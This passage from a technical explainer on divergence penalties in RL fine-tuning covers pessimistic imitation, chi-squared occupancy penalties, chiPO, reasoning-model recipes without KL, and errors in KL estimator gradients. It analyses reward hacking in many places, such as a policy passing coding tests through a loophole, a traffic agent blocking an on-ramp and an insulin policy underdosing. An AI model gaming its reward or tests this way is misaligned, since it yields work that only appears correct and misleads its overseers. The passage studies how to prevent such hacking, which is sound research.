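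If α is small enough, the true model of the demonstrator stays among the kept ones with high probability. (For a probability of at least 1 − δ, α has to be below δ times the true model's starting weight.) While it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Lowering the base policy's probabilities can only raise the KL from it, so for any policy π,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{demonstrator})\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{pessimistic imitator}).$$

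A KL budget measured from the pessimistic imitator is then at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrator. In the opening example, the people never take the action, so the pessimistic imitator gives it zero probability and no agent with a finite KL can take it. The agent also can't switch behavior after some event while using little KL, because programs that plan such a switch no longer add probability to an average. The paper describes this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

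Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator in a small simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom quits once the recommendations look clearly wrong. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the travel agent. Over 32,768 time steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Clients wanted a recommendation in only three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help in about 4% of those steps.

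The requests for help become rarer with time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, even over an unlimited future. Their total number can still grow without limit. If the probability fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, the sum of cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps. Designers also have to set α below the starting weight of the true model, which they can only estimate. A person's behaviour would presumably take a very long program to describe, so this weight would be tiny. With α set that low, the imitator would keep a vast number of models and might ask almost constantly at first.

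The agent that optimizes reward against this base policy has the same problem. Where the kept models disagree strongly, every action may have a large KL, so Cohen and colleagues allow the agent to ask a person instead of acting. They also know of no practical way to build such an imitator for a language model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to endorse one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

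The remedy might also keep an AI too close to human behaviour. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan stops working when people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another thought that rewards can extend further than behaviour, since a person might gladly reward an AI for curing malaria even if they would never have taken the same steps. The paper accepts that staying close to human behaviour could limit superhuman performance, and claims only that the method would allow results that are decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

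In a further comment, the reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, whose pixels are changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. The reader suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, for instance to a summary of the conversation as well as its tokens. A page of empty replies would have a strange summary, but the base model might not assign it a low probability, and the reader noted that this would need testing.

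## Measuring states visited instead of actions taken: the chi-squared occupancy measure

KL compares two policies action by action. In reinforcement learning, one can also compare policies by their *occupancy measures*, the distributions of states and actions they visit over time. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that a penalty for leaving the base policy should compare occupancy measures instead of action probabilities, and should use chi-squared divergence instead of KL. A designer can make either change without the other.

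For a state *s* and an action *a*, the occupancy measure of a policy π is

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big],$$

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The policy's reward is the average of the reward function over this distribution.

### Small changes in dose, large changes in blood sugar

One of their examples is a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which an agent chooses insulin doses. The true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy reward prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. A policy optimized for the proxy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy. In any state, the two policies choose doses with nearly the same probabilities, but the small shortfalls add up and leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

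For example, suppose the base policy's doses vary independently from step to step, and the optimized policy lowers the average dose by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the doses are normally distributed with the same spread under both policies, the KL is 0.005 nats per step. Over 1,000 steps, the total dose falls by an average of 100 of these standard deviations, while the standard deviation of the total is only about 32 of them. In all but about one in 1,300 episodes, the patient therefore gets less insulin than the base policy's average total.

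Now suppose another policy changes its actions just as much at each step, but in a way that has no effect on the patient. For both policies, the KL averages 0.005 nats per step and sums to 5 nats over the episode. Only the KL between occupancy measures differs, at 0.005 nats for the harmless policy and many times more for the one that withholds insulin.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing the average divergence between action distributions cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward. This holds for every penalty strength and for a wide class of divergences. In their counterexample, the base policy has a small chance at each step of leaving a good state for a bad one with higher proxy reward, and the optimized policy doubles that chance. As the episode gets longer and the chance gets smaller, the average divergence falls towards zero, but the agent still spends about a third less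 time in the good state than under the base policy.

The summed KL does not fall towards zero in this counterexample. In general, the discounted sum of the action KLs is at least as large as the KL between occupancy measures, so a cap on the sum also limits the change in occupancy. But in long episodes, a cap on total KL can block many small, harmless changes, a problem that came up in Cohen and colleagues' experiments.

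For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, measuring KL over states visited is equivalent to measuring it over actions taken, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in this case the KL between occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of the KLs between next-token predictions.

### A heavier penalty for rare events

The chi-squared divergence between two policies' occupancy measures is

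$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}-1\right].$$

KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If a state becomes 10,000 times more likely, the ratio is 10,000 and its logarithm is 9.2. The difference is largest for events that the base policy almost never produces. The table adds chi-squared to the earlier example of an event that the base policy produces once in a million responses.

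| Probability of the event under the optimized policy | KL, in nats | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

A chi-squared cap of 5 keeps the probability of the one-in-a-million event below 0.23%, while a KL cap of 5 nats lets it reach 41%. The chi-squared cap also limits ordinary selection. Keeping only the best 1% of the base policy's responses gives a chi-squared of 99, almost the same as raising the event's probability to 1%. The KL is 4.6 nats for the selection and 0.08 nats for the rare event.

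Chi-squared is useful because it limits how far any average can move. Let *R* be a reward with mean *m* and standard deviation σ under the base policy, and let *x* stand for an outcome, such as a response. The changes in probability add up to zero, so subtracting *m* from the reward does not affect the difference between the two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[R]=\sum_x \sqrt{\pi_0(x)}\,\big(R(x)-m\big)\cdot\frac{\pi(x)-\pi_0(x)}{\sqrt{\pi_0(x)}}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

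The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. Here those sums are σ² and the chi-squared divergence.

The limit σ√(2*K*) on the gain from *K* nats of KL requires a reward with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, while the chi-squared limit requires only a finite variance. The chi-squared limit therefore rules out the construction in which the mean of a heavy-tailed reward rises by a fixed amount while the KL goes to zero. With a tail probability of *t*⁻³ and a target gain of 10, moving the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 lowers the KL from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raises chi-squared from 100,000 to 100 million.

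If the variance is infinite, the limit is infinite too, and the construction works again. For example, with a tail of *t*⁻¹·⁵ and a threshold of 100 million, a policy can raise the average reward by at least 10 with a chi-squared of only 0.01.

Even a finite variance can be large enough to make the limit useless in practice. When the code-optimizing agent uses its thousandfold speedup trick in one run out of 100 instead of one in 1,000, the chi-squared is only 0.08. The base policy already uses the trick, so the standard deviation of its speedups is about 32, and the average gain of 9 equals the maximum the inequality allows. Limiting chi-squared protects well against exploits the base policy hardly ever finds, but poorly against those it already uses occasionally.

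### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues define a *correlated proxy* as a reward whose correlation ρ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. A policy trained to maximize average speed stopped a car on a highway on-ramp, which let highway traffic flow freely but left the cars behind it waiting indefinitely.

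This definition places no limit on how much the two rewards differ in states that the base policy never reaches. It also covers learned rewards. For instance, if a reward model's mean squared error under the base policy is a tenth of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.9.

Let *G* be the optimized policy's gain over the base policy in true reward and *G̃* its gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The central theorem is

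$$G\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})}\Big).$$

The proof scales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then subtracts ρ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − ρ². Again by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, optimization can raise the remainder's average by at most the square root in the formula. Any rise in the proxy beyond that must come from the true reward, and dividing the excess by ρ converts it into a gain in true reward.

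With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared of 1, for example, the square root is 0.6. If the proxy reward rises by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the proxy rises by only 0.5, the bound is negative, so the true reward may have fallen.

The bound suggests a training objective, the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²). The base policy has no gain and no divergence, so its bound is zero. The policy that maximizes the objective therefore has a bound of at least zero, and its true reward is no lower than the base policy's.

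### What the bound does not promise

The guarantee rules out falling below the base policy, but it does not ensure any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for every correlation between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which some policy raises both rewards but the bound is never above zero, and another in which maximizing the bound leads to the best policy under the true reward. Which of these a real task more closely resembles has to be tested empirically.

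The bound does not cover policies that visit states the base policy never reaches. It also depends on ρ, which a designer cannot calculate without some true rewards to compare with the proxy rewards. A designer who overestimates ρ will set the penalty too low for the guarantee to hold.

The bound is also very conservative at high levels of optimization. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the proxy's gain is at most √χ², and the bound is positive only if the gain exceeds √(1 − ρ²) times that maximum. Best-of-*n* sampling has a chi-squared of *n*²/(2*n* − 1) − 1, or roughly *n*/2. The table shows the correlation needed for the theorem to guarantee an improvement when proxy scores are normally distributed.

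| *n* | Chi-squared | Proxy gain, in standard deviations | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 49 | 2.51 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 499 | 3.24 | 0.99 |

If the proxy and true rewards were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, best-of-1,000 would raise the true reward by 2.9 standard deviations. The theorem must also hold when the proxy's errors are as harmful as the correlation allows, so it guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 7.2 standard deviations.

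For policies trained by reinforcement learning, the bound is even weaker. A policy with a KL of *K* nats has a chi-squared of at least *e*ᴷ − 1, so a KL of 20 nats implies a chi-squared of at least 485 million. The proxy would then have to rise by thousands of standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed anything, unless the correlation were almost perfect.

### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on actions and on occupancy, each with KL and with chi-squared, in the following environments.

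| Environment | True reward | Proxy reward | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merging | Short commutes | Average speed of all cars | Imitates a standard model of human drivers |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Includes political costs | Omits political costs | Imitates hand-written and real government strategies |
| Insulin dosing | Patient's health | Puts the cost of insulin first | Imitates a standard controller |
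| Chatbot | Score from an 8-billion-parameter reward model | Score from a 70-million-parameter reward model | 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, fine-tuned on demonstrations |
| Tomato gridworld | Tomatoes watered | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered | Trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions |

A program can calculate the KL between action distributions directly from the two policies' probabilities, but it has no formula for their occupancy measures. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell the optimized policy's states and actions from the base policy's. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. Writing ℓ for its output, the training reward becomes

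$$R'(s,a)=\tilde R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\widehat{\chi^2}}}\,e^{\ell(s,a)},$$

where the estimate of chi-squared is the average of *e*^ℓ − 1 over the optimized policy's own states. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy. In the glucose environment, the researchers compared the discriminator's output with the exact log ratio and found it a good approximation.

To keep the method stable, the researchers capped the penalty on any single state and action, and they dropped the highest and lowest 1% of values when estimating chi-squared. Without the cap, training ended in numerical errors. These safeguards weaken the link to the theorem, since the cap cuts off the steep penalty on rare states that makes chi-squared attractive. Dropping the extremes also makes the estimate a poor measure of drift. If a policy raised a one-in-a-million event to 1% of its steps, the divergence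 would be about 100, and the estimate could leave out nearly all of it.

The next table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
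| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State–action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State–action occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| State-only occupancy KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State-only occupancy chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
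| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy in every environment. The last row gives results for a policy trained directly on the true reward, which is impossible in practice but included for reference. Two of the penalized policies beat it in the gridworld, so it is not a strict upper limit.

The glucose results show that switching from actions to occupancy can matter far more than switching from KL to chi-squared. With KL, moving from actions to occupancy raised the true reward from −73.4 to −48.9. Also changing from KL to chi-squared raised it only to −47.6. When the penalty compared actions, chi-squared did slightly worse than KL, and none of the 21 combinations of divergence and penalty strength beat the base policy.

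The choice of divergence mattered more in the gridworld, where replacing KL with chi-squared raised the true reward from 6.86 to 9.17 for state–action occupancy but made almost no difference for action distributions. In the pandemic simulator, the best result came from KL between state-only occupancy measures. The traffic results were close together, except that state-only occupancy with chi-squared barely beat the base policy.

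The chatbot experiment compares only the two divergences, because the action and occupancy measures are the same in that setting. Chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81, but the standard deviation across seeds for KL was 0.27, about twice the difference. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the base policy's, the median win rates were 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL. These results do not show that a well-tuned chi-squared penalty produces better chatbots than a well-tuned KL penalty.

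Chi-squared was more reliable, however. Its win rates ranged from 52.0% to 54.0% over the five seeds, while KL's ranged from 11.9% to 53.8% because the policy in one KL run hacked the reward. Chi-squared also achieved a higher true reward than the base policy at five of the nine penalty strengths tested, while KL did so at only two. Working across more strengths is useful because the researchers chose the best strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer usually cannot do.

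### Chi-squared in preference training

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, arrived at chi-squared by studying the problem of limited data. A reward model trained on the base policy's responses is accurate on average for those responses, but the optimized policy may favour others. They prove that the reward model's average error under the optimized policy is at most roughly its root-mean-square error under the base policy times √(1 + χ²). This bound again follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, and KL has no such property.

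Their method, χPO, changes one term in the DPO loss. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the probability ratio between the policy and the base policy, χPO uses the ratio plus its logarithm. This corresponds to penalizing chi-squared and KL divergence together. The KL term is needed because, under chi-squared alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and DPO can then no longer rewrite the reward in terms of probabilities. A KL term of any positive weight prevents this.

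For example, suppose there are four possible responses. The base policy gives the first half the time, the next two, *A* and *B*, once in 2,000 times each, and the fourth the rest of the time. The true reward is 0.5 for the first response, 1 for *A*, and 0 for *B* and the fourth. The two candidate reward models are the correct one and one that swaps the rewards of *A* and *B*. About 14% of datasets with 1,000 comparisons contain neither *A* nor *B*, so the developer can't use them to tell the two models apart. Suppose the developer ends up with the wrong model, which gives *B* a reward of 1.

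With β = 0.05, the KL-penalized policy gives *B* 96% of the time and has a true reward of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the base policy. The policy with the mixed penalty gives *B* only 0.5% of the time and the first response 99% of the time, for a true reward of 0.50. It does well because the reward model, though wrong elsewhere, is accurate for the first response, which the data cover thoroughly.

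A larger β would have prevented the KL-penalized policy from failing in this small example, since its true reward is 0.47 at β = 0.15. Huang and colleagues also construct a more complex example in which no value of β gives DPO a comparable result.

They prove that, with a suitable β, χPO comes close to the true reward of any policy that the data cover well. The shortfall is at most proportional to

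$$\sqrt{\frac{(1+\chi^2)\,\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where *n* is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of policies the method can choose from, and χ² is the divergence of the policy used as the standard of comparison, not of the trained policy. For a policy that keeps the best half of the base policy's responses, 1 + χ² is 2. For one that keeps the best 1%, it is 100, so the same guarantee requires 50 times as many comparisons. DPO's corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class, because the method may end up there.

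The proof assumes that the class contains the best policy under the mixed penalty, and the constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of the true reward. The best β also depends on quantities the developer does not know. A default β does not require them but gives a weaker guarantee, with 1 + χ² outside the square root.

### Other divergences in the same family

KL and chi-squared are both *f*-divergences, which average a convex function *f* of the probability ratio *x* over the base policy's responses. KL uses *x* log *x* and chi-squared uses (*x* − 1)². KL with its arguments swapped uses −log *x*, and total variation distance uses half of |*x* − 1|.

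Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, analysed many members of this family in a setting where the developer collects new human preferences during training. They proved that the total shortfall over *T* rounds grows only as the logarithm of *T*. The choice of divergence affects only a constant factor in the bound, which is 1 for KL, less than 1 for KL mixed with chi-squared, and at least 1 for KL in the opposite order. Chi-squared alone and total variation do not meet the theorem's conditions.

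This is much weaker support for chi-squared than the results on preference data, partly because Wu and colleagues measure each policy's shortfall against the best policy for its own penalized objective. Changing the penalty changes that objective, so a smaller shortfall under the mixed penalty need not mean a higher true reward. In their simulations, the shortfall was also smaller under the mixed penalty than under KL, but the simulations had only ten possible actions and rewards that were linear in a set of features.

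The theory also assumes that the true reward is among the reward models the method can learn. Under that assumption, new preferences would eventually correct any error, so the results do not cover a proxy that stays wrong however much data the developer collects, such as the one that rewards cheap insulin treatment.

### Occupancy for agents that use tools

Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and occupancy measures to differ once developers train language models over long conversations or with tools. Whether they do depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, including every tool's output, only one history leads to each state. Tool outputs may be random, but their probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. The KL between occupancy measures is then the discounted sum of the KLs between next-token predictions, just as it is for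 a chatbot.

Occupancy is useful only if the developer describes the state more coarsely, for example by which files the agent has changed or which accounts it has opened. With a description based on files, two agents that write very different text but leave the same files would count as similar. The choice of description matters because a discriminator given only files cannot detect an agent that has started sending emails.

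Estimating the occupancy measure also takes more compute than calculating KL. For KL, the developer needs only the base policy's probabilities for the tokens that the agent has already written. The discriminator also needs runs of the base policy, and in every round of training the algorithm collects as many of these as it does of the current policy, which roughly doubles the agent time. Since the base policy never changes, a developer could store its runs and reuse them, but the discriminator might then memorize them.

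Rare states remain hard to measure. A sample of 10,000 base-policy states will almost certainly miss an event whether its probability is one in a million or one in a trillion. If the optimized policy produces the event 1% of the time, chi-squared is 100 in the first case and 100 million in the second. The discriminator would flag the event as unusual in both cases, but it could not tell them apart from the sample.

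## Reasoning models trained without a KL penalty

Since 2025, many developers of reasoning models have removed the KL penalty. These models write out a long chain of reasoning steps before they answer. Developers train them largely by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the result, for example by comparing the final answer to a math problem with the known one. Using a program instead of a learned reward model removes the main argument for staying close to the base policy, which was that reward models score unfamiliar text unreliably.

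### Recipes that dropped the penalty

Many of these recipes modify GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. GRPO samples a group of responses to each problem and scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The original objective also includes a penalty of β times the KL divergence from a frozen reference policy.

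*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, removes the KL penalty. The paper argues that RLHF aims to align a model without moving it far from where it started, whereas a model learning long chains of reasoning can diverge a great deal from its initial version, "thus this restriction is not necessary". This explains why a penalty might hinder learning, but not why moving far from the initial model would be harmless. To guard against reward hacking, the researchers rely on the reward itself, a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else.

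DAPO, a reinforcement learning method without a KL penalty, raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from near 0% to 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek's training of the same model had reached 47%. In a step-by-step comparison, plain GRPO reached 30%, and five successive changes brought it to 50%. Removing the KL term was not one of the five, so the comparison does not measure how much the removal helped.

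*UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to write very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the KL penalty, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default algorithm. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that without the penalty a policy may drift into incoherent or irrelevant output. The DAPO researchers did see gibberish and repeated words in excessively long responses. They attributed this to GRPO weighting every response equally, which gives each token of a long response less influence, and they addressed it by weighting all tokens equally.

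In *Lecture 10*, Lambert reports that developers are now dropping the KL penalty from recipes for agents that use tools. By his account, the developers of the open-weight model GLM-5 removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no KL penalty or reference policy. Lambert also helped develop TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. In the TMax experiments, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero.

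### How much a given β allows

Other recipes keep the penalty. Lambert gives β = 0.05 as the current setting in Open Instruct, an open-source training library. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested values from 0.05 to 1 when the current policy wrote all the responses, and 0.005 in an asynchronous setup, where slightly outdated copies of the policy write them.

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward has a KL of at most 1/β. The base policy has no penalty, and no policy can gain more than 1 in reward over it, so any policy whose KL exceeds 1/β has a lower penalized reward than the base policy. The limit is 20 nats at β = 0.05 and 200 nats at β = 0.005. GRPO raises the limit further by dividing the reward by its standard deviation within each group. If one response in a group of 16 is correct,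 the standard deviation is 0.24, and dividing by it has the same effect as cutting β to about a quarter.

Exponential tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *e* to the power 1/β, so it also gives the accuracy of the best policy.

| β | Factor on the odds | Accuracy if the base policy solves 1% | Accuracy if the base policy solves 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 28 | 22% | 76% |
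| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A β of 0.3 or 1 therefore limits how accurate the policy can become, while 0.1 or less barely does. Shah and colleagues found that accuracy fell as β rose, even between 0.05 and 0.1, where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on 500 competition problems dropped from 64.0% to 61.4%. In theory both of these penalties allow nearly perfect accuracy, so the stronger one probably just slowed learning over the 250 training steps.

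In the asynchronous setup, training was unstable without a penalty, and β = 0.005 was enough to stabilize it. A penalty with a limit of 200 nats can hardly keep a policy close to its base, but it can discourage sudden large drifts.

### A large KL under an accurate checker

Lambert shows a run in which OLMo-2-7B, an open model, learned from verifiable rewards directly after pretraining, with no KL penalty (β = 0). Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL from the reference policy rose and then fluctuated, a pattern Lambert calls healthy. If the reward came from a learned model, the same curves could also result from overoptimization, because the proxy reward keeps rising in that case too. But when an accurate checker provides the reward, it closely tracks true performance, so a rising KL alongside it is not evidence of harm.

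Accuracy can improve with little KL. If the base policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a policy can solve it half the time with a KL of only 1.6 nats. But if the base policy would find a solution once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, solving the problem reliably takes 92 nats. Sampling from the base policy would never find such a solution, so training has to get there gradually, through easier problems and partial skills. In that case, a large KL means the policy has learned something the base policy could not do.

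Much of the KL in a real run probably comes from neither source. DAPO's training allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens, and small changes at each token can add up to a large total. Learning a required format also adds KL, just as learning a stock phrase does. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, for example, the checker reads only an answer placed between two specified markers, so the model learns to use them every time.

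Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that a penalty can remove some of this drift. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, and with a stronger penalty it reached the same training reward at a lower KL. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty similarly raised the proxy score at a given KL, but it did not raise the gold reward. When the checker is accurate, the training reward is close to the gold reward, so a model that reaches the same training reward at a lower KL is more likely to have reached the same gold reward too.

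The distinction between useful learning and reward hacking is harder. Suppose the base policy solves a programming task honestly 1% of the time, and 0.1% of the time it passes the tests by exploiting a loophole. These policies all pass every time:

| Policy | Share of passes that use the loophole | KL from the base policy, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy's passing responses, in their original proportions | 9% | 4.5 |
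| Honest solutions only | 0% | 4.6 |
| Loophole only | 100% | 6.9 |

The last two policies differ by 2.3 nats, which would be undetectable in a run with 100 nats of other drift. If the loophole were the more common route under the base policy, the loophole-only policy would have the lower KL. Without a KL penalty, all three policies score equally on the training objective. With one, the first scores highest, but at β = 0.05 it beats the loophole-only policy by only 0.12 of a reward point.

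A developer needs a second check to detect the loophole, such as tests the policy has never been scored on. To find out whether KL gives any warning of such hacking, the developer would have to log KL and the results of the second check throughout the same run and see whether KL changes when the policy starts to fail the check.

### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so training code estimates KL from sampled tokens. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explains the estimators that most code now uses. For a sampled token or response *y*, write *R* for π(*y*)/π₀(*y*), the ratio of its probabilities under the optimized and base policies. The estimators are

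$$k_1=\log R,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log R)^2,\qquad k_3=\log R+\frac1R-1.$$

The first estimator, *k*₁, is unbiased, so its average over many samples approaches the true KL. But it is noisy, which is why Coste and colleagues used the second. Suppose the base policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability and the optimized policy chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. The KL is 0.020 nats, but a single sample gives a *k*₁ of either 0.18 or −0.22, with a standard deviation about ten times the KL. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* addresses this noise with an estimator that replaces part of the random sampling with an exact average.

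In the same example, *k*₂ averages 0.0199, so its bias is tiny. The extra term in *k*₃, 1/*R* − 1, averages zero under the optimized policy, so it adds no bias. It also cancels most of the noise, so every sample of *k*₃ is between 0.016 and 0.027.

These advantages depend on the policies being close. For the earlier policy that always opens with a token to which the base policy gives a probability of 1 in 22,000, *k*₁ on that token is 10, the correct KL, while *k*₂ is 50 and *k*₃ is 9. The *k*₃ estimate is one nat too low because 1/*R* averages 1 only if the sample includes the other opening tokens, which the policy never writes. If it wrote one of them once in a million responses, *k*₃ would be unbiased again, but the missing nat would come from single samples with values of around a million. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) disputes the common claim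 that *k*₃ is strictly better, because it can be severely biased or have infinite variance when the two distributions differ greatly in their tails.

According to PyTorch's documentation for one implementation, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens are sampled from the policy being measured. On other tokens the result is still never negative, so it can be mistaken for a KL, but it estimates neither the forward nor the reverse KL. In asynchronous training, where an older copy of the policy generated the tokens, a logged KL is therefore only approximate, and the error grows with the lag.

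An error in measured KL matters more when an algorithm uses the measurement to make decisions. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) train against a learned reward model with no KL penalty. They adjust the reward to allow for errors in that model, and use KL, as a measure of drift, to decide how large an error to allow for. The best version of their method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO.

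### Penalties that push the wrong way

In 2025, Tang and Munos pointed out that common code for the KL penalty follows the wrong gradient. The mistake is to estimate the KL from samples, add the estimate to the training loss and let the software differentiate it. KL depends on the policy in two ways, through the log ratio and through the choice of which responses the policy samples. Differentiating the estimate captures only the first. The correct gradient is

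$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log R\;\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

The factor in front of ∇log π(*y*) is the strength of the pull on response *y*. When it is positive, a training step lowers the probability of *y*. The correct gradient has a pull of log *R*. Differentiating *k*₁ gives a pull of 1 for every response, whatever the base policy's probabilities. Because probabilities must sum to one, these pulls cancel on average and leave only noise. Differentiating *k*₂ gives exactly log *R*, so *k*₂ produces the right gradient even though it is a biased estimator. Differentiating *k*₃ gives 1 − 1/*R*.

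| *R*, the ratio of optimized to base probability | Correct pull, also from *k*₂ | Pull from *k*₃ | Pull from *k*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −1 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | −6.9 | −999 | 1 |

GRPO uses *k*₃ in this way. The pull never exceeds 1, no matter how much more likely the response has become, so the penalty is weakest against the responses that KL is supposed to discourage most. Liu and colleagues note that this situation is common late in training.

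Tang and Munos show that the *k*₃ loss penalizes KL with its arguments reversed, KL(π₀‖π). In the earlier example of the leaked password, raising its probability from one in a million to one half gives a KL of 6.2 nats in the usual direction but only 0.69 in the reverse direction. A developer who sets β with the usual direction in mind would get about a ninth of the intended penalty in this case.

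A second error is that many implementations penalize each token for its own KL but ignore its effect on the KL of later tokens. If an early token leads to text that is unlikely under the base policy, that token is penalized for its own KL but not for the later KL it causes. Tang and Munos write that these errors may affect the TRL and Open Instruct libraries, and that they appear in GRPO's published pseudocode.

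Adding *k*₁ to the reward instead of the loss, as InstructGPT's training did, gives the correct gradient. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with *k*₁ in the loss and β = 0.5, the run was nearly indistinguishable from one with no penalty. Shah and colleagues found that *k*₁ in the loss sometimes made training unstable, and that *k*₃ in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried. GRPO's arrangement, *k*₃ in the loss, was stable but less accurate than *k*₁ in the reward. At β = 0.05, the Qwen2.5 model scored 61.3% on competition mathematics with GRPO's arrangement and 64.0% with *k*₁ in the reward. On college biology, a subject it had not trained on, the scores were 52.5% and 64.7%.

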